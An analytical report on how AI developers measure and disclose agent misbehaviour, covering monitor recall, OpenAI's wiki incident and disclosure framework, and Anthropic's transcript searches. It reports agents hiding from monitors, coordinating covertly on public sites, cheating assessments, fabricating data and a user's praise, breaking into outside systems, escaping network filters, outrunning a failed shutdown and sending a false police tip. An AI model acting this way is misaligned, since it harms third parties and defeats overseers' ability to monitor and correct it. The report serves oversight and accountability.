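The formula also assumes that every transcript offers an equal opportunity for misbehaviour, but most coding work is routine. If an agent would only scheme in a situation that arises in one in 10,000 transcripts, then 10 million transcripts contain 1,000 relevant ones. Finding no scheming in them is consistent with the agent scheming in up to 0.3% of those situations, even with perfect recall.

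The bound does not cover activity that no monitor reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk report, describes an agent that launched other agents outside the monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. If the agent had done something less conspicuous, the published rates would have been the same.

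### Why the rates cannot be compared

OpenAI's moderate alerts come to at most about 0.01% of transcripts, and Anthropic's most common categories each come to less than 0.01% of completions. These rates use different units, so their similarity is coincidental. If a typical run contains 100 completions and the cases are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% of completions means that about 1% of runs contain a case. If the cases cluster in a few runs, the share is much smaller. OpenAI also counts alerts at a severity level it defined, including alerts from its own tests, while Anthropic counts cases by type of behaviour.

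Even when two companies use the same unit and definitions, differences in recall could reverse their ranking. For example, each might monitor a million transcripts. The first confirms 20 cases with a recall of 80%, which implies 25 real ones. The second confirms 10 with a recall of 20%, which implies 50. The second company's published rate is half the first one's, although its agents misbehave twice as often.

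Rates from a single company are also hard to compare over time, because the monitor can change. When Anthropic let its prompt-reading monitor reason before reaching a verdict, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. OpenAI uses its most powerful models as monitors, so its monitor probably changed during the five months its figures cover.

Such figures are hard to compare over time. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 prepared to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off in less than 0.001% of completions. In April the nearest category for Mythos Preview was below 0.01%. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't establish a tenfold improvement, and the true rate in April could also have been below 0.001%. The April category was also defined differently, covering any permissions looser than the user probably intended. Anthropic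 used "very rare" for rates below 0.0002% in April and for rates below 0.001% in September. In one of the September cases, an agent had to count alerts to which no human had responded. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and then reset the counter.

The two sets of figures also cover different traffic. The April monitoring left out most evaluations, whereas the September figures include evaluation transcripts. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published the day before the September card, that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. Adding this traffic can raise or lower the rate of flagged behaviour, depending on whether it is more or less risky than the traffic already monitored.

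The safeguards around a model also affect the rate of flagged behaviour. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 might be slightly more inclined than Mythos 5 to distort a user's wishes when instructing other agents, but added that the change in frequency could come from new safeguards and new instructions for those agents rather than from a change in the model.

An old monitor can also catch a smaller share of a new model's misbehaviour. In some tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than Anthropic's earlier released models at completing a hidden side task without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A falling rate of flagged behaviour could therefore mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more.

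The effect of the tasks is easiest to see in Anthropic's training data, where automated classifiers check the model's attempts at practice tasks. One classifier flags attempts in which the model uses or searches for passwords or keys it shouldn't have. It flagged none of Mythos 5.1's attempts on a fixed set of tasks that the company had also used for earlier models, but 0.43% of attempts on the full range of tasks from that model's training. The model and the classifier were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of tasks.

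### What would make them comparable

Anthropic had the same judge model check several Claude models for false claims about their own work, and compared them on tasks they had in common. The judge flagged Opus 4.6 in 0.59% of attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 0.18%. Because the tasks and the judge stayed the same, this is much better evidence of improvement than two rates from different months of ordinary use.

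Fixed tasks have their own bias. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic notes that one test partly reuses sessions in which earlier models behaved badly, so a new model that behaves equally badly, but in different situations, would look better than it is. A developer would therefore have to publish rates from current use alongside results on fixed tasks.

To interpret the rates from current use, readers would need the exact number of cases, the denominator in both completions and runs, and the coverage for each kind of work, with deliberate tests listed separately. When a developer replaces its monitor, it could run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few weeks and publish both results, so that readers could see how much of a change in the rates came from the monitor. Comparing companies would also require shared definitions of each behaviour and its severity, and a shared set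 of test transcripts for measuring every monitor's recall.

Recall is the hardest of these figures to supply, because rare behaviours seldom appear in a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor passed as harmless. If a behaviour occurs in one such transcript out of 100,000, reviewers must read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Developers can instead plant known cases, as Anthropic did, or read transcripts that came close to being flagged. With enough planted cases of each type, a developer could publish separate recall figures for deleted files, false claims and sandbagging, and readers could put those values into the formula for zero.

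In September Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour beyond its system cards, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria would help readers tell whether a new disclosure reflects a new problem or a change in the criteria. They would make rates comparable only if they also required Anthropic to report the denominator of each rate and the recall of the method used to flag behaviour.

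## Incident reports from developers and discoveries by outsiders

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German website as a message board. OpenAI had not made the incident public when outside researchers revealed it. Twelve days later, in September, the company published criteria for disclosing incidents.

### The wiki incident

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents made test edits on a wiki's practice page on 11 May and began posting collections of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the links as spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

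Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that OpenAI's agents were exchanging tips on the wiki about how to cheat on OpenAI's assessment tasks and how to hide from human monitors. When the moderator deleted pages, the agents made backup copies and told each other where to find them.

In late August a group of researchers calling itself the Nightingale Collective found the wiki while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. The group, which includes Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, published its findings on 4 September. Reuters ran Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* the same day.

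At first the evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial. The edits came faster than people can type, about half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But anyone can choose a username or rent an Azure server. The researchers also found that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site, which is harder to explain if the agents belonged to someone else. OpenAI confirmed its role after the Reuters report.

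Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the attack on Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that other OpenAI agents had broken into in July. Some staff may have known for longer. Nolan writes that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the wiki. If that was the stop on 22 June, someone at the company knew 74 days before the public did. But Seetharaman and Satter place the employees' visits after the episode, and whoever stopped the agents may not have told the executives.

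OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction between the Hugging Face attack, which had security consequences for another company, and the wiki activity, which looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderator had to clean up after the agents. One outside expert considered the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and it promised a framework within weeks.

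Meanwhile, other researchers had linked the agents to at least 12 more sites by 9 September, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Agents made almost 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki to help each other with tasks. They exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and the university's public visitor statistics recorded their queries.

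A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported likely agent activity on at least 14 sites. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and many lacked independent confirmation. Volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually couldn't tell which company had run them. OpenAI could check the posts against its own transcripts, but by then it had acknowledged only the German wiki.

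### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the promised standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. It covers misalignment incidents in training, testing and use by customers. The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push* lists unauthorised actions, coordination between models and attempts to evade oversight among the subjects of future reports. The wiki incident would therefore qualify for inclusion, whether or not it was a security incident.

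Any OpenAI employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether the case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The employee who flagged the case can ask for it to be published, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that technical staff decide whether to publish. Employees who disagree can go to senior leadership, so the final decision stays inside the company.

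Reviewers place each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes.

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, generally involving third parties | None |

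OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack, the most severe incident it has acknowledged, would have belonged on the third track, which has no deadline. The company may publish an initial notice during its investigation, but it doesn't have to.

A report describes what happened, any harm it caused and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. OpenAI may publish one before it has explained or fixed the problem. Previously, it often waited until it could combine several cases, or included them in the next model's system card. The company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

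Reviewers must judge which cases deserve a report, because OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing every unusual output. It hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. For now, two careful reviewers could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same case. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases, as Forlini points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

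### The first six reports

OpenAI published six reports along with the framework. Two concern the summaries that a model writes of its own work during a long task so that it can continue later. An unreleased model from the Astra family, OpenAI's newest, included instructions unrelated to its task in 27 summaries. One instruction was to ignore messages from the developer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, left itself instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. One agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed making up plausible values and admitting it only if the user asked.

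In the third case, a model was looking for earnings figures for a county in California. It used an access key that someone had left exposed online but still couldn't get the figures. It then made them up and attributed them to the source the user had named.

The other reports describe agents sending files or messages where they shouldn't have. Models uploaded files to public websites, once to create a source they could cite and once to search for an image. Agents in separate training runs left each other messages in an internal software repository. Finally, agents working together on a spreadsheet shared it through a public website, although their instructions allowed only local files. OpenAI blamed this partly on a faulty file system, which it said it had repaired.

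OpenAI warned that these cases don't show how often its models are misaligned. It also said the six reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about and did not reflect the full severity of the incidents the framework covers.

The warning about frequency soon proved justified. The report on uploaded files described two occasions, in October 2025 and January 2026. On 25 September OpenAI confirmed 53 instances in which images from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of model training had ended up on image-hosting sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. The two disclosures may overlap, but anyone who judged the scale of the problem by the first would have greatly underestimated it.

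One of the six reports does include a rate. OpenAI detected instructions to conceal something in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. Astra may well be more honest, but OpenAI's tests also found that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. If its summaries also reveal less, part of the eightfold drop comes from cases the monitor missed.

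For four of the reports, the discovery dates show how long OpenAI took to publish them. Most of these dates come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

| Behaviour | Occurred | OpenAI discovered it | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated instructions in summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 38 |
| Instructions to conceal mistakes | During GPT-5.6 Sol's training | 9 July 2026 | 69 |
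| Exposed key and made-up earnings | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 114 |
| Upload to create a citation | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 114 |

Even the quickest of the four took more than twice the framework's 12 business days, counting from discovery. All four predate the framework, though, so they don't show that OpenAI is missing its targets. OpenAI took about seven months to discover the citation case, and no publication deadline could have shortened that part of the delay.

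An incident on 20 September became public much sooner. A research model in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it. The public learned of this within about a week, along with OpenAI's decision to pause training of its most capable models. Readers can learn more about OpenAI's safeguards from this account than from most of the six reports, because it separates the time taken to notice the problem from the time taken to stop it.

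### Tens of thousands of episodes

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Mills's unnamed sources described behaviour such as models bypassing restrictions, setting up message boards or trying to avoid monitors. The total included failed attempts, and the sources expected it to grow.

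Some episodes come from tests in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the sources knew of no real-world harm from most episodes. Retellings can easily omit or exaggerate these qualifications. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) presents all the episodes as behaviour that the companies induce for internal safety testing, but Mills writes that some of it happened in the real world.

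The number of tests could explain much of the total. Anthropic and other developers do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed the experiment so that the model couldn't complete its task without escaping, and most tests probably give a model much less reason to try.

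OpenAI had also disclosed more than six episodes, since the report on the Astra summaries alone covers 27. If OpenAI had monitored a million summaries during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, a number invented for this example, the 2.15% rate would amount to 21,500 episodes in a single report. Mills's figure of tens of thousands of episodes also includes Anthropic's, with no breakdown by company.

The number of episodes from ordinary use would be more informative than the total, because testers who provoke misbehaviour can produce as many episodes as they have time for.

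### Which incidents become public

Some incidents are much more likely to become public than others. Agents that misbehave on a public website leave evidence that anyone can find. OpenAI's agents used both DseWiki and the internal software repository as message boards, but outsiders could have discovered only the activity on the wiki. A list of incidents found by outsiders will therefore overstate the share of misbehaviour that happens on the open web. It will also over-represent agents that post a lot, such as those that made 13,000 edits in a week, compared with agents that only read pages they shouldn't.

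An incident may also become public because a developer has to notify the organisation it affected. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal. The Australian Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September. Once the agency knew, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether the incident stayed private. Such incidents are more likely to become public than purely internal ones, but they may take longer because they generally go on the framework's slowest track. A delay of 84 days is almost a quarter, so a quarterly count by date of publication would often put these incidents in the wrong quarter.

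Sometimes the affected organisation or an outside researcher reports an incident before the developer does. The Standard notes that OpenAI acknowledged a recent intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it publicly. An acknowledgement that follows such a report is little evidence of whether the developer would have disclosed the incident on its own.

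Novelty also affects which incidents developers publish. OpenAI left out the wiki partly because it resembled earlier cases. A developer that consistently leaves out familiar cases will report a kind of misbehaviour when it first appears and then stop, even if it happens ten times as often a year later, so a drop in reports could mean that the misbehaviour has become routine.

How a developer classifies events has a similar effect. OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unanticipated ways, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it didn't consider any of this a breach. Mills describes attempts to hack sites, including some belonging to the US government. A count of breaches would leave these events out, even though they might qualify as unauthorised actions.

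Evidence on legal and commercial pressure is harder to assess. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine the wider pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Outsiders can't settle this without the company's internal messages. OpenAI was preparing a stock market listing, since delayed, which gave it a reason to avoid bad publicity but doesn't show that anyone acted on that reason.

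The framework also depends on employees who are willing to flag cases. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that this could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right about the reason, their former colleagues may become more cautious about flagging cases that involve sensitive evidence. OpenAI could show whether this is happening by publishing how many cases employees flag each quarter and how many it decides not to disclose.

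Finally, cases that are easy to explain tend to come out sooner, because the two tracks with deadlines are for cases that need little investigation. The shared spreadsheet may be one such case, since OpenAI could point to a faulty file system. This may give readers the impression that most misbehaviour has a simple technical cause. The 27 Astra summaries are some evidence against a strong bias of this kind, because OpenAI published that case sooner after discovery than the other three in the table above, even though it saw no obvious reward in training that would explain the summaries.

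### How much discretion developers need

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a late September post that the company's review had been slower than he would have liked. In the post, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, he said OpenAI was trying to balance transparency with understanding petabytes of agent logs and working with the affected organisations. Some delay is justified, because if a developer describes a security flaw before the site's owner has fixed it, other attackers can use it. A developer that publishes too early may also blame the wrong model or miss other victims.

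Errors can spread quickly when an official account is missing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents with automatically written summaries. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), wrongly says the wiki incident began in May 2023. Another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), wrongly places it in spring 2024. Careful investigation helps to avoid such mistakes, and a short official notice with the correct date would also help.

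Critics object mainly to the developer deciding for itself what to disclose. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that lawmakers should expand existing transparency laws, because those in the US don't cover events like the wiki incident. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an AI research organisation, wants AI held to the standards of other high-risk scientific research.

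Voluntary answers to politicians have been unreliable too. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki. A legal duty may therefore have led to a disclosure where a request from politicians had failed. However, the Commission wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the Reuters story.

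The critics have the stronger case about the wiki. OpenAI's reasons for caution mostly concern the details of an incident, so in July it could have announced that agents had used an outside website as a message board, without naming the site or explaining the cause. OpenAI also said it stayed silent because the incident didn't belong in a category it disclosed, and more time with the logs wouldn't have changed that. Altman's argument is more convincing for cases such as the Medicare portal, where OpenAI had to find out which files the agents had opened. But it doesn't justify taking 84 days to tell the agency that something had happened.

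The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened. Voluntary disclosure also puts the most thorough developer at a disadvantage, because finding and publishing more incidents makes it look worse than its competitors. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, said the company hopes its framework will inform shared standards and regulation. A common rule would reduce the disadvantage only if it also covered how thoroughly each company must search for incidents.

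### Estimating the incidents nobody has found

When a developer and outsiders both search for incidents, researchers can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many incidents neither found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose that a developer finds 40 incidents in half a year, outsiders find 10, and 4 incidents are on both lists. The outsiders' list can serve as a test of the developer's search, which found 4 of those 10 incidents, or 40%. If the developer also found 40% of all incidents, its 40 cases imply a total of 100:

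estimated total = developer's cases × outsiders' cases ÷ cases in common = 40 × 10 ÷ 4 = 100

The two lists together contain 46 different incidents, so 54 would remain undiscovered.

The estimate holds only if the two searches are independent, meaning the developer is just as likely to find an incident that outsiders have found as any other incident. This is unlikely, because outsiders can only find incidents that leave a public trace. The invented figures below produce the same two lists.

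| Incidents | Number that occurred | Developer finds | Outsiders find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a public trace | 25 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Without a public trace | 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 325 | 40 | 10 | 4 |

In this case the formula still gives 100, less than a third of the real total. The developer finds 40% of the incidents with a public trace but only 10% of the others. The outsiders' list includes only incidents with a public trace, so the formula applies the 40% rate to all incidents. For incidents with a public trace, the formula gives the correct total of 25 (10 × 10 ÷ 4).

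The estimate can also be too high. Suppose only 52 incidents occurred, 36 of them in traffic that the developer monitors closely. The developer finds all 36, and outsiders find two of them. The other 16 happened in setups the developer barely monitors, where it finds four and outsiders find eight, with two in common. The lists again contain 40 and 10 incidents with 4 in common, but this time the estimate is almost twice the true number. We therefore can't tell from the lists alone whether there were 52 incidents or 325.

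The two searches also influence each other. After the Nightingale report, volunteers looked for other sites with similar posts, and OpenAI had good reason to search its logs for the same pattern. If one discovery leads both sides to the same other cases, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, even though the number of undiscovered incidents of other kinds hasn't changed.

Even with independent searches, an overlap of four is too small for a precise estimate. If the true total were 100, the overlap would vary by chance between two and six about nine times in ten, giving estimates from 67 to 200. With so few matches, a single matching error also matters. If one of the four were missed, the overlap would fall to three and the estimate would rise to 133. The two OECD entries, for example, describe the same wiki incident, but anyone matching cases by date would treat them as different events.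 What counts as one incident is also unclear. DseWiki could be counted as one incident, as thousands of unauthorised edits, or as part of a larger incident that includes the chemistry wiki and the text-sharing sites.

Outsiders also see only what the developer publishes. If the developer in the example published six of its 40 cases, chosen at random, there would be about an even chance that none of them matched the outsiders' list, and the formula would then divide by zero. By 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged one site, while volunteers had found likely activity on at least 14. The company's recall on these sites could still have been much higher than one in 14, because it may have known about others without saying so, and some of the sites may have had nothing to do with its agents.

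OpenAI could make the outsiders' list more useful by stating, for each site, whether its agents were involved and when it first knew. Readers could then calculate what share of these incidents OpenAI had found before outsiders did. The result would apply only to incidents that left a public trace, and it would depend on OpenAI dating its own discoveries honestly.

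## Searches of stored transcripts after an incident

A developer can also search its stored transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic did so several times between July and October 2026, and twice had to add to what it had already reported.

### Three incidents, then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted the first search. On 23 July Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure a model's hacking skills by having it attack practice targets. By the next day staff had found three incidents, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. In six of 141,006 runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

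According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built these evaluations, had left it with access. In one incident it got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without stored transcripts, these break-ins might never have been discovered.

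The earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic admitted in August that it had generally checked evaluations only afterwards, using automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. A hypothetical 5% sample would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six runs.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and explained why its July search had missed it. To save time, the company had used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decided where and how to look. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation, and one recorded a break-in from January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its practice target.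 It tried eight times to abandon the task, then broke into an outside organisation's machine and gained administrator access with a password it found there.

The July search's figure of 141,006 leaves out the transcripts that the agent overlooked, although its exactness makes the search look complete. Casar (2026), one of the members of Congress who had questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face, asked Anthropic on 2 September which period, models and kinds of evaluation the runs covered. He also asked whether the company could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. A fourth became known a week later. An answer to his first question might have exposed the gap sooner. Irregular had built the evaluations in all four incidents, so a list of every run in its environments could have shown which transcripts were missing from the search.

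### How a two-stage search works

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, more than any staff could read. One person reading a transcript a minute without a break would need 915 years.

Anthropic chose to search all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and those from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It also included transcripts from reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks on which a model trains), the logs of subagents (agents that another agent launches) and other material.

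A scan that takes little compute then checks every transcript for simple clues. Anthropic's scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. These clues don't show whether the model did anything wrong, because a harmless visit to a webpage also leaves them. The scan sent 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, to the next stage.

In the second stage, Claude reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts. This costs far more per transcript, but a model can consider the task and the surrounding actions. People then have to check the transcripts it flags. If the model flagged one in a thousand harmless transcripts, they would still have about 9,200 to read.

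The share of incidents a search finds is the product of the shares kept at each step. Suppose the searched set contains 90% of all incidents and the scan passes on 80% of those. If the model and the human reviewers then each recognise 95% of the incidents that reach them, the search finds 65% of the total. Even a perfect model and perfect reviewers would raise this only to 72%, because the incidents missed by the first two steps never reach them. For example, if an agent runs a ready-made script that contacts an outside server and the transcript records only the script's name, the scan finds no address and discards the transcript before the model can review it.

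Serious incidents are too rare for a random sample of the discarded transcripts to help much. If ten of the roughly 472 million contained one, staff would have to check about 122 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A second scan using different clues is more promising. For example, the runs in the four known incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a scan for unusually long runs might find cases that contain no web address.

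Anthropic reported that the search found all four known incidents again. This is a useful check, but staff already knew what those incidents looked like when they designed the search. Even in an unbiased test, finding four out of four would be consistent with recall as low as 47%, at 95% confidence.

The size of the search also affects any rate a reader calculates from it. In July, Anthropic had found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. The fourth incident brought the total to seven, or one in 69 million transcripts in the larger search. The second rate is about 2,900 times lower only because Anthropic added millions of transcripts in which Claude was doing something else.

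### What "none found" covers

Anthropic says the larger search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". This finding applies only to the transcripts it searched, and Anthropic does not name customers' conversations among them. It also depends on what the company considers similarly severe. There could still be many milder cases, or serious ones in traffic that Anthropic didn't search.

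An earlier result had an even narrower scope. In August Anthropic reported that automated monitors had found no examples of a model breaking out of its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to reach outside resources. The finding covered only recent internal evaluations of unreleased models that ran in Anthropic's own sandbox software. The July incidents didn't contradict it, because they happened in Irregular's environments, where the internet connection was already open, but a reader who remembered only the words "no examples" could easily think they did.

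### The report of 9 October

A month after the larger search, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four categories of milder cases. The examples below come from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
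| Exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to finish its calculations. |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | An unreleased model had to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, it submitted the real form, several times in the same evaluation. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. |
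| Getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Claude Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph was taken. It found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and queried the server directly. |
| Using URL shorteners to get round limits in a tool that fetches webpages | Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and other models did this. |

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations and gave less detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. A White House statement called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

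The report covers evaluations and Anthropic's internal use of Claude, but not customers' use. Anthropic presents the cases as examples and refers to those it has identified "to date", so they can't be taken as a full count.

The university case shows how much a search's findings depend on the severity threshold. Running commands on someone else's server through a security flaw looks like unauthorised access, which all four earlier incidents also involved. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe. That is reasonable if Claude used the flaw only to finish its calculations, since in the earlier incidents it stole passwords and, in one case, deleted records. But a stricter reviewer could have put the university case in the same class. If its transcript was in the September search, that reviewer would have reported another incident of similar severity.

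The September search may also have missed some of these cases because it looked for signs of internet access. Those signs are suspicious when a model should be offline, as in the hacking exercises, but Haiku 4.5's task involved live webpages, so a web address in its transcript was normal. The second stage would have flagged the false tip only if it also involved judging which forms Claude should have left alone.

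The search may not have covered some other cases. In one, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work, and the model obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee. The kinds of transcript that Anthropic named in September don't include everyday use by staff, though its list was incomplete. According to the White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the company discovered the incidents in late September, after it had published the results of the larger search.

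### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The Philadelphia police published their own statement about the false tip, so outsiders can compare two accounts. The dates below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* and The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip | Who can confirm the date |
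|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Haiku 4.5 submits the tip | 0 | Police and Anthropic |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 | Anthropic |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 | Police and Anthropic |
| 8 October | Company representatives meet police officials | 82 | Police and Anthropic |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police publish their accounts | 83 | Anyone |

The two accounts agree on the main facts. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them, and that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. But the police could not check the discovery date of 28 September and only repeated what Anthropic had told them. The White House's "late September" presumably comes from the company as well.

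The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and 72 of them passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster detection would have made a much bigger difference than faster reporting. If Anthropic had called the police on the day it discovered the tip, they would have learned of it only nine days earlier. Those nine days are still hard to justify, since in July Anthropic had notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations three days after finding the break-ins.

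The accounts differ more in how they describe the tip. In it, Claude claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The police stressed that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a murder. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. An automated check of the whole transcript for broken instructions could therefore have flagged nothing.

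According to the police statement, Anthropic said it discovered the tip and then terminated the automated testing process responsible for it. If that process had been running all along, it had another ten weeks to submit forms on randomly selected websites, which could add to the count of such cases. Most of these submissions would probably have been harmless, and some may have ended up in spam folders that nobody has checked.

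### What late discovery does to quarterly figures

A quarterly report can list only the incidents a developer knows about when it publishes. The 2026 disclosures show how long it can take for the public to hear of an incident.

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | First quarter (January) | Third quarter | Third quarter (9 September) |
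| Earliest of the three break-ins reported in July | Second quarter (April) | Third quarter (24 July) | Third quarter (30 July) |
| False tip to the police | Third quarter (18 July) | Third quarter (28 September) | Fourth quarter (9 October) |

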